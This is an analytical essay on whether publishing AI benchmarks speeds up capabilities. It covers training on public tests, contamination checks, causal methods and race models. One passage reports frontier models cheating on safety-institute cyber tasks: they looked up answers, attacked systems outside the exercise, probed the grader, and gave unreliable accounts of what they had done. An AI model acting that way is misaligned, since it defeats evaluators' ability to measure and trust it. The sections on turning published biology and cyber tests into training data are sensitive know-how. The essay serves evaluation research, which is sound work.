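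According to *Synthetic Sandbox*, two later projects, MLE-Dojo and MLE-Smith, extended OpenAI's MLE-bench to a larger and more varied set of tasks to allow broader evaluation. The added tasks have the same features that make MLE-bench usable for training. An evaluator who publishes 75 tasks may therefore contribute to a much larger collection usable for training.

### Training on the questions themselves

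LAB-Bench shows more directly what a model can gain from published test questions. It was designed to measure useful scientific work and covers practical biology research, including finding information in papers, working with DNA sequences and spotting mistakes in laboratory instructions. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) say in *LABBench2* that they hope this successor to the test will help advance AI tools for research.

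AI companies and governments also used LAB-Bench to judge how dangerous models were. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that OpenAI used it to assess biological capabilities that could be a precursor to helping with a bioweapon. OpenAI also wrote its own open-answer version of the multiple-choice questions on faulty laboratory instructions. The US and UK AI safety institutes included LAB-Bench's DNA questions, known as SeqQA, when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

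FutureHouse, the laboratory behind LAB-Bench, also used SeqQA for training. In the Aviary experiments, Narayanan and colleagues used 500 publicly released SeqQA questions to train the agent that had begun at 1%, which was based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. They first trained it on 2,841 successful attempts collected with the help of a larger model, which raised its score substantially. Eight further rounds of training on the agent's own successful attempts added 14 percentage points. The researchers measured these results on unpublished questions written by the same procedure.

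The trained agent scored 86% on new questions when its final answer to each was the most common of 32 attempts. The safety institutes had reported 87% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model. The set-ups differed, and the small agent was less accurate with a single attempt. Even so, training on questions that the institutes were using to assess danger brought a small open model close to one of the best commercial models of the time.

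Even fewer training questions were enough to improve the agent on another part of LAB-Bench, which tests finding facts in scientific papers. The agent started at 30% and reached 72% on held-out questions after training on 149 others. Most of this gain came from copying successful attempts, and later practice added only a little.

These gains are real for the kind of question tested, but part of what the agent learned has nothing to do with biology. For example, SeqQA numbers positions in a DNA sequence from one, while the agent's tools number them from zero, so the agent had to learn to convert between the two. It also did better on its training questions than on new ones. The experiments did not test whether training on SeqQA made the model better at other biology, or at anything that could help someone make a weapon.

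There is similar evidence in cybersecurity. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training open models on 658 tasks from security competitions. The largest model's average score on three standard cyber tests rose from 22.0% to 31.9%. The researchers had removed tasks that also appeared in those tests, so the gain came from practice on similar problems. That meets the condition that practice must carry over to other tasks, at least between sets of competition puzzles, which are much easier than attacking a defended network.

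### How much a public set adds

Defenders of publication can reply that large developers build far more training environments than any evaluator publishes, so another small public set hardly affects them. This claim is hard to check because large developers rarely disclose how many environments they have. But it is plausible, since OpenAI could quickly replace the vulnerabilities in ExploitBench when it needed new ones, and developers can also buy training environments. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* publishes a leaderboard of models' cyber skills and separately advertises practice labs for AI training.

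Suppose each doubling of the number of environments brings the same improvement. If a developer with 10,000 suitable environments adds 658 more, it gets about 0.09 of a doubling. If a developer with 100 adds the same 658, it gets about 2.9 doublings, or roughly 32 times as much improvement. The reply is therefore convincing only for the first developer.

Even a large developer may have few tasks in some narrow fields. If writing a test required rare expertise, such as knowledge of industrial control systems or unpublished laboratory methods, a few examples could show the developer's staff what to build more of. An evaluator should therefore compare the new tasks with what developers already have in the same field, rather than with their environments for ordinary programming.

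Smaller developers have more to gain, but they need computing power to use what they download. Attempting every MLE-bench competition once takes up to 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. Training could require a hundred attempts at each, or 180,000 hours. Narayanan and colleagues put the cost of one SeqQA attempt with their small model at $0.00066, so a hundred attempts at each of 500 questions would cost about $33, not counting the training itself. Price alone would deter many small groups from training on MLE-bench, but a university laboratory or a hobbyist could afford to train on SeqQA.

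Much of the raw material is also already public. The Kaggle competitions were online long before OpenAI collected them, and CTF-Dojo's tasks came from past competitions. An evaluator adds selection, a working set-up and a reliable grader. OpenAI's staff went through 586 competitions by hand to choose the 75. This work may save a small developer months of skilled labour, and the publisher is responsible only for the part of any acceleration that comes from that saving.

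The trained SeqQA agent is a case of proliferation, since Anthropic's model could already answer such questions. Developers on the MLE-bench leaderboard, by contrast, often used the leading companies' own models and got better results from them than simpler agent programs had. Small groups may therefore advance what the best available systems can do without training a large model.

### A checklist for evaluators

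An evaluator can ask these questions before releasing a test. The first matters most, because the tasks are much less useful for reinforcement learning without a supply of scores.

1. Is the grader public? Check whether outsiders can run it as often as they like on their own computers, as they can with MLE-bench. A panel of experts who read each answer cannot score thousands of attempts a day. Withholding the grader achieves little, though, if the files include short correct answers, since anyone can write a program to compare them.

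2. Can others reproduce the tasks? Find out whether an outsider could set up the same workspace, reset it after each attempt and afford to run it many times. OpenAI supplies preparation scripts and a ready-made workspace for MLE-bench, but each attempt is slow. In a test like "Make-me-say", the human participant limits the number of attempts. A developer could substitute a second model, though the first might then get better at steering models than at steering people.

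3. How many tasks are there, and how easily could someone make more? *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) counts seven tasks in RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, against 75 in MLE-bench. The raw number can mislead if a program generates the questions. Laurent and colleagues produced the 400 DNA-sequence questions in LABBench2 from 20 types of task, with 20 variants of each. Anyone who has the templates and the program for checking answers could produce many more.

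4. Does the grader give partial credit? Look at what it records for a failed attempt, because the published headline may hide a more detailed score. MLE-bench reports medals, but its graders also give each submission a numerical score. A developer can train on that score even if the evaluator never publishes it.

5. Are reference solutions available? A weak model that almost never succeeds can start by imitating worked solutions, and go on to learn from its own attempts later. Check the web as well as the release. OpenAI forbids agents to look up solutions during an MLE-bench attempt, but many successful ones are public on Kaggle, and a developer who is training a model does not have to follow the rules of the test.

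## Measuring whether a published test changed the pace

Publishing a test may not have sped anything up, even if developers can easily train on it. To measure the acceleration, an evaluator needs to estimate when models would have reached the same level without the publication. Private tasks of the same kind can show how much of the rise in test scores is inflation. Progress on skills with no published test suggests how fast the tested skill might have improved anyway, and a measure of general ability helps the evaluator judge whether those skills are a fair comparison.

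### Comparing public tasks with held-out ones

The evaluator has to plan the first comparison before releasing the test. They split the tasks at random, publish one half and hold out the other. If a later model does much better on the public half, it has probably seen those tasks in training. Without a random split, one set may be harder than the other, which is the problem with comparing Astra's scores on the older and newer versions of ExploitBench.

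An evaluator who has already published every task can write new ones and use both sets to test a model trained before the release. If that model scores 30% on the public tasks and 25% on the new ones, the new tasks are probably about 5 points harder, and only a larger gap in later models suggests inflated scores on the public tasks.

Rewording the public tasks is a poor substitute for writing new ones. *LeakScale* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave versions of the same language models extra training on equal amounts of material containing different test tasks. They could then compare results on the same tasks between a version that had seen them and one that hadn't. Exposure raised accuracy for every model tested, in both Python and the database language SQL. When the researchers reworded the tasks, the advantage was still about 6 points on average under one rewording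 and 4 under another. Some of that may be real learning, but an evaluator who treated the reworded tasks as unseen would underestimate how much exposure had inflated the scores. Evaluators also can't apply a standard correction, because exposure to SQL tasks helped one model more than three times as much as another.

Faulty tasks also distort scores. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models repair real software. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of the 138 problems it examined that models often failed, at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. A model can pass such a problem by remembering the one solution the check accepts. Once models have solved most of the sound problems, further gains may therefore come from memory more than skill.

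Held-out tasks don't help if a model can get the answer without solving the task. The AI Security Institute looked for this in cyber tasks where a model must find a hidden string. All five models it tested sometimes broke the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least, in 7.8%. The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems outside the exercise and probed the evaluation software for answers. The true rates may be higher because the institute's automated monitor could have missed some cases. Asking the models was unreliable because they described their behavior as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

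The institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks training techniques strongly influence how often a model cheats. A new training method could therefore change a model's score without changing its skill, unless evaluators find the runs with cheating and discount them. Publishing a test can make this error larger if its solutions end up online, where a model can find them. Anyone comparing scores from before and after a release should run both sets of tests with the internet off.

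### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has built a test of how well models find flaws in industrial control software. It publishes half of the tasks and holds out the rest. For comparison, it has private tasks on reviewing network designs for weaknesses, a related skill for which nobody has published a test. It also tracks general ability, measured as the average score on twenty unrelated private tests. The table gives the best score of any model, in percent.

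| Measure (invented data) | Rise in the year before publication | Score at publication | Score a year later | Rise in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control software, published tasks | 12 | 30 | 62 | 32 |
| Control software, held-out tasks | 12 | 30 | 54 | 24 |
| Network design, private tasks | 12 | 32 | 46 | 14 |
| General ability | 10 | 40 | 52 | 12 |

The score rose 32 points on the published tasks but only 24 on the held-out ones, so about 8 points of the first gain are inflation. The evaluator uses only the held-out tasks from here on.

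Next it compares the two skills, using a method that statisticians call difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the tested skill and subtracts the change in the comparison skill:

(54 − 30) − (46 − 32) = 24 − 14 = 10.

The estimated effect of publication is 10 points, assuming the two skills would otherwise have improved by the same amount. That assumption is plausible because both rose 12 points in the year before.

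However, publishing the test may also have affected network design, the comparison skill. If developers moved staff from network design to control software, that would have slowed progress in network design and made the estimate of 10 too high. If practice on the published tasks also made models better at network design, the estimate would be too low. Comparing network design with general ability helps to check for both problems. Each rose 2 points more than it had in the previous year, so neither problem is apparent.

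The evaluator can also express the effect as time. Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 54, which models reached in 12 months. At the comparison skill's rate of 14 points a year, the same 24 points would have taken about 20.6 months, so publication led models to reach the threshold between eight and nine months earlier. This conversion assumes linear progress, which is a bad approximation when scores are close to 0 or 100.

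### How a new training method misleads the calculation

Now suppose that publication had no effect, but that in the same year developers adopted a new form of reinforcement learning that works well when a program can check the answer. A program can confirm a flaw in control software by running an attack on it, but only an expert can judge a review of a network design. The new method therefore added 10 points to the first skill and nothing to the second. The numbers in the table would be the same, so the calculation would still give 10.

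Let *b* be the true effect of publication, *m*₁ the new method's effect on the tested skill and *m*₀ its effect on the comparison skill. If nothing else differs, the calculation gives

*b* + (*m*₁ − *m*₀).

The training method cancels out of the comparison only if it improves both skills equally. Matching trends in the year before publication don't show that it does, because the method didn't exist then. Controlling for general ability doesn't help much either, since an average over twenty tests can hide a large gain on a few of them.

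A better comparison would be another skill that a program can check, such as finding flaws in medical device software. If that skill also rose 24 points without a published test, the estimated effect falls to zero. If it rose only 14, the new method is a much less likely explanation.

Real models improve unevenly. *CurveShift* (2026) separates agents' overall level from the pattern of tasks they pass, and finds that the pattern also changed between earlier and later generations, by different amounts for different developers. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared scores on software repair and difficult science questions for 34 models from ten developers. The two scores tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.72, but the relation between them was five times steeper for Google's models than for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek also shifted its emphasis from reasoning to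 coding. If a coding test had been published just before that shift, someone comparing the two skills in DeepSeek's models could have mistaken the effect of the shift for an effect of the test.

The choice of comparison skill can matter as much as the data. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on several attack skills. Average success rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, and from 51% to 52% in evading detection. The 15-point gain in exploitation is 14 points larger than the gain in evasion, but only 9 points larger than the gain in network attacks. Neither difference measures the effect of a publication, and the network score couldn't have risen by more than 6 points because it started at 94%.

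An evaluator can test the method by rerunning it with a false publication date. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that set out to double its output with AI, used a similar check. The researchers tried to separate the effect of new model releases from that of staff's growing experience with the tools. When they entered a release in August 2025, when there had been none, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases, because their method was picking up a general trend over time. A benchmark study has the same fault if it finds an effect in months when nobody published anything.

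Evaluators also choose when to publish, and they tend to build tests for abilities they expect to improve soon. Faster progress after publication might therefore mean only that they predicted correctly. If an ability was already improving faster than others, scores from earlier years will show it, but a sudden advance that experts expected would still look like an effect of the test.

### Why the capability trends do not identify a cause

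The best-known trend figures for AI have no comparison group. The highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Over the same period, developers spent far more on computing and trained models to reason at length before answering, and dozens of new tests appeared. All of these could have contributed to the rise, and the index gives no way to separate their effects.

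Rising scores as tests became more common are weak evidence that the tests changed the pace, because almost any two things that grow over time will rise together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that a set of benchmarks had in common, and that a model's release date alone explained about half of the differences in that factor. Adjusting every benchmark for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but the drop was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

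*Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on tests developers present as safety measures often track models' general ability. The title refers to passing off ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites that work in arguing for experiments that measure how much harm people could do with a model's help. *One Capability or Many?* and Amin find that newer models' scores on ordinary ability tests also rise together, but neither repeats the comparison with safety tests. Studies of acceleration should therefore subtract general progress first, since a rising score on a dangerous capability evaluation may mostly reflect a model that is better at everything.

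The cyber trend is steeper and has changed more. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The length grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost 6-fold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted, and the institute was unsure whether they marked a new, faster trend.

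The two estimates are not a before-and-after comparison, because the institute was revising its figure for a trend already under way, and the February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024. The two newest models also came close to the limit of what the tests could measure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that both passed nearly all of the longest tasks, even though the institute capped the amount of text they could process on each. When models pass the longest tasks in a test, the time horizon depends heavily on assumptions about tasks the test doesn't contain.

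The same article gives METR's estimate for software engineering, where the length of tasks AI models can complete had been doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024, slightly faster than the institute's February estimate for cyber tasks. If published cyber tests had sped up cyber skill in particular, one might expect it to improve faster than general programming, and up to February it did not. This is only weak evidence against an effect. Programming has even more public tests than cyberattack, so publication could have sped up both. Cyber skill also depends on programming skill, and a gain in either is likely to show up in the other.

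### Zero Energy, a test that models had not seen

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range that developers probably had no chance to practise on. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the range in 11 out of 11 runs, not counting one that an unrelated fault cut short, and that its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

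The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the company's research network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

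There is indirect but fairly strong evidence that the range was private. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the range and said it "was solved the first time we used it". *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10 to 13 November, about three weeks before the institute announced the results. The models had no internet access during the tests, so they couldn't look anything up. OpenAI therefore had little opportunity to train them on this range.

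OpenAI could have trained its models on ranges similar to Zero Energy. SpecterOps, the security company that helped build Zero Energy, also sells ranges for testing AI models, according to its page *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI bought any, but even a private range can resemble ones a model has practised on.

The Astra models succeeded on a network that was new to them, so their cyber ability is very unlikely to be mostly memorised answers. The result doesn't show how they acquired the ability. They may have learned it from published tests, since training on CTF-Dojo's competition puzzles improved models' scores on puzzles they had not seen. They may also have learned it from OpenAI's own training tasks, or gained it as part of a general improvement in programming and reasoning.

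Models beat Zero Energy the first time it was used, though it had not been published, so a test can become too easy just because models have improved. This also weakens a common argument that developers must be training on public tests because models master them so quickly. As an example of that speed, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the co-founder of a security firm who said that his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

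For the same reason, a missed forecast is weak evidence of acceleration. An evaluator can use predictions that experts recorded before a test came out to estimate what would have happened without publication. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The prediction was wrong, and publication of the range can't have been the reason. If the institute had published the range in the summer, many people would have blamed the publication.

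The difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol may be smaller than the success rates suggest. The institute acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger processing budget or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy was than its earlier ranges, so the result is hard to place on the cyber trend.

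An error in the router's settings also made the range easier than the institute intended, because the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network. No security staff were watching, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. These conditions limit what the result implies about attacks on real companies, but they matter less for judging whether the models had memorised answers, because the models still had to find their own way through an unfamiliar network.

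### What a convincing study would need

No study appears to have isolated the effect of publishing a benchmark on the pace of AI progress. *LeakScale* uses a method close to what such a study would need, but it measures how exposure changes a score, not when models acquire an ability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer to answering the question. It divides benchmarks into those that developers optimise for and those they do not, then estimates models' capability from each group. The estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher on average, equal to about two months of progress. When the researchers divided the benchmarks at random, they got gaps almost as large, so they could not rule out chance.

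If targeting benchmarks gave models a large lead in the skills those benchmarks test, the lead should have shown up in this comparison. But the comparison covers benchmarks in general, and results may differ in small or specialised fields. Any gap would also reflect both score inflation and real gains. In addition, a developer can choose not to optimise for a public benchmark.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied a related question using difference-in-differences, comparing software developers who used Anthropic's Fable 5 with other developers over the same period. It identified the model from a line that Anthropic's coding tool can add to the record of a change. It found that better benchmark scores did not really lead to more finished work. A study that measures only benchmark scores could therefore find an acceleration that makes little difference outside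 the test. A study of a dangerous capability should also include a task closer to the feared harm, such as a private cyber range.

Choosing at random which tests to publish would remove much of the doubt about timing and training methods. An organisation with twenty finished tests of different skills could publish ten at random and run all twenty privately for a year. A new training method might still improve some skills more than others, but on average it would be no more likely to favour the skills with published tests.

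Twenty tests would be enough to detect only a large effect. Suppose that yearly gains differ between skills with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the average gains of the two groups would then have a standard error of

10 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 4.5 points.

An effect of 10 points would probably be distinguishable from chance, but one of 3 points would not, even though 3 extra points a year could mean that models reach a threshold months earlier. The organisation would also have to withhold ten useful tests from everyone else for a year, which is a drawback if other evaluators need them.

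Even this experiment would miss a general speed-up, because scores on the ten withheld tests would rise too, and subtracting one group from the other would remove the effect. Every comparison between skills has this problem. To detect a general speed-up, researchers would have to compare developers or countries that had access to the tests with others that did not, but published tests reach nearly all of them at once.

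## What models of technology races say about sharing capability information

A published test result can change how fast a rival works even if the rival never practises on the test. A developer that learns it is just behind may hurry, while one that learns it is far ahead may take more care. Simplified models of races between self-interested competitors give conflicting results. In some models, sharing information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous, while in others competitors can slow down only if they can see what their rivals are doing.

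Most of this work calculates the chance of a disaster rather than when a capability arrives. The two are linked because competitors in these models usually gain speed by taking fewer precautions, but a result about the chance of disaster may not hold for the speed of development.

### When knowing more makes teams less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and *μ* equally likely. The team then chooses only its safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

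A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team's AI works, it receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model has a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own, in each of three situations: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

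With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, a team that knows nothing about capabilities expects to win half the time. Lowering its safety from 1 by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/2. But its AI also becomes *ε* more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected utility by *ε*/2. The gain is no larger than the loss, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

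If each team knows its own capability, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/2 in equilibrium. A weak team loses little by skipping precautions, because they only benefit a team that wins, and a weak team rarely wins. The more capable team always wins in this equilibrium. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

When both capabilities are public, the gap between them, Δ, determines the risk. The team behind can overtake a leader with safety *s* by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. That pays if *s* − Δ is more than the (1 − *e*)*s* it would get by letting the leader win, which means whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is large enough. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.3, it accepts a 70% risk of disaster to stay in front. Averaged over all possible gaps,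 the risk is

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12,

or about 42%. The table gives this case and two others, calculated from the paper's formulas for two teams.

| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows only itself | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

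Publication can make the race safer when there is less enmity, as in the second row. The trailing team has less to gain by overtaking, so a team leading by 0.3 can maintain a safety level of 0.6.

In the third row, capability matters far more than cutting corners, and all the risks are lower. But publishing capabilities makes the race about seven times as dangerous. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also take large risks if they are close in capability.

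A developer learns its own capability from an internal test, and its rivals learn it if the developer publishes the result. In the first row, testing raises the risk by 33 points and publishing raises it by another 8. This would suggest that building the test does more harm than publishing the result only if teams start out not knowing their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought that starting point was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's large developers already test their own models, so only the last two columns apply to them.

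The model's winning score can also serve as a rough measure of how early the AI arrives. In the first row, the average winning score is 0.33 when the two teams know nothing about capabilities, 0.67 when each knows only its own, and 0.75 when both are public. In the model, the extra speed and the extra danger both come from skipping precautions.

### How much a small lead is worth

The team with the higher score always wins in that model, even if it leads by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, with the same choice of safety and the same payoffs as before. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

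1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the two-team version of the earlier model.

Publishing capabilities makes states compete less if it shows they are far apart, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, but it leads them to cut back on safety if it shows they are close. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (*m*), or how much a small lead helps a state win the race. When a small lead helps little, close rivals have no reason to take risks, and publication mainly prevents the risks that weak states take because they don't know how far behind they are. When a small lead settles the race, close rivals take large risks. In simulations with *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information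 is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

Publication doesn't always do much harm in a decisive race. At those same settings, the formulas for unlimited *m* give a risk of about 49.5% whether or not capabilities are public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to be more decisive in the final stages of a race and in well-established fields than it is early on. In AI, how decisive a lead is probably depends more on the prize. Several companies can sell good cyber tools at once, so a small lead is unlikely to decide that competition. But a developer that automated AI research slightly before everyone else might stay ahead permanently. If so, this model gives more reason for caution about publishing scores that show developers are close on automated research than on most other abilities.

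The paper illustrates its results with historical cases. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were mass-producing long-range missiles. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. The paper argues that credible information about the real numbers might have prevented the race. For AI, that favours independent evaluation over a developer's own claims.

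The launch of the satellite Sputnik in the same month had the opposite effect. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority, but it hurried after the launch and put a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race.

The authors chose these cases to show how the model works, so the cases don't test it. The missile case also fits the model only if one treats the American belief as a private estimate. If Khrushchev's boast counts as public news, a state that thought it was far behind raced harder, the opposite of what the model predicts.

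In both models, a team or state that learns about a rival can move effort from safety to speed, but it can't increase its total resources, and nobody can join the race late.

### Firms that can respond to each other

Real developers adjust their level of caution as a race unfolds. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would pace development without government intervention.

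Each firm can set its development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability *A* is the total of its past speeds, so *A* never falls. The safety threshold *X* is the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. *X* differs from the capability thresholds in developers' policies, which mark a fixed level of danger.

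Let *D* be how far the more capable firm is above the safety threshold. There is no risk while *D* is zero or less. Above zero, a disaster can happen at any time, with a hazard rate *λ*(*D*) that stays the same or rises as *D* grows. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models remain too capable until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, firm 1 earns profit at the rate exp(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂). That profit rises with the firm's own progress at rate *α* and falls with its rival's progress at the smaller rate *β*. Firm 2's profit works the same way.

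The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold advance at speed *g*, so there is no risk. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader decides whether to wait for it.

The result depends on the effective hazard, *λ*ₑ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the real, changing hazard. There are three regions:

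- If *λ*ₑ < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If *λ*ₑ lies between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If *λ*ₑ > (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The limits are easiest to understand when the hazard is constant. Each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) when both race than when both pace. If the hazard is below that, neither firm wants to pace. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress continues to hurt it. If the hazard is above that, a firm wants to pace even if its rival keeps racing.

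Suppose, for illustration, that *α* is 1 per year, *β* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.5. The limits are then 0.1 and 0.5 per year, or about a 10% and a 39% chance of disaster in a year. If the chance of disaster is between these limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

In this model, greater danger makes restraint easier. Dangerous capability evaluations might therefore help firms slow down by convincing them that the hazard is higher than they thought, which a good score in mathematics would not do. This is an inference from the model, since Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms already know the hazard. A reassuring result could instead lower firms' estimate of the hazard to a level at which they only race.

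### Why delay makes pacing harder

Firms usually have internal models more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by supposing that a rival sees a firm's capability only after a lag *L*, when the firm deploys the model. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with the other firm pacing, and races forever once it sees that the other has departed from pacing.

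The threat of a race deters cheating less when the lag is long. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't go faster than the cheater, so the lead is permanent. In the region where racing and pacing are both possible, there is a longest lag at which pacing survives, provided the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)*α*.

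If the hazard in the invented example is a constant 0.2 per year above the safety threshold and firms discount future profits at 0.3 per year, the paper's formula shows that pacing can survive a lag of up to about 14 months. If the hazard is only 0.15, firms have less to fear from a race, and pacing survives only if the lag is under about seven months. If the hazard is so low that only racing was possible before, no amount of transparency helps. Pacing can survive any lag when the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)*α*.

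The paper concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an organisation such as METR work inside the company. Transparency makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

The assumption that an internal AI system has no effect until deployment understates the effect of secrecy. If a firm can use a hidden system to speed up its own research, its secret lead grows during the lag before deployment, and pacing becomes harder to sustain than the race model implies.

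Outside evaluators can also be slow to notice what a model can do. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) assumes that tests can miss an ability but never detect one that isn't there. If tests have the same sensitivity *k* at every capability level, the chance that evaluators have detected a threshold crossing is 1 − exp(−*kd*), where *d* is how far the model's true level is past the threshold. With *k* = 2, evaluators don't have an even chance of having detected the crossing until the model is about 0.35 units past the threshold. Full access can shorten this lag, but the tests limit how much.

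### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a repeated race online. Each participant played a company developing a technology against one competitor. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also immediately earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who advanced furthest won 100 points, and the players split the prize if they tied.

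A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race, though this did not harm their rival. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose unsafe moves half the time faced a 30% risk.

The data did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered before collecting it. People in the 90% group did not choose safe moves more often than people in the 60% group, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

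The researchers added the 10% group later. It did differ from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One caption describes more unsafe choices at the higher risks, while the regression estimates indicate fewer.

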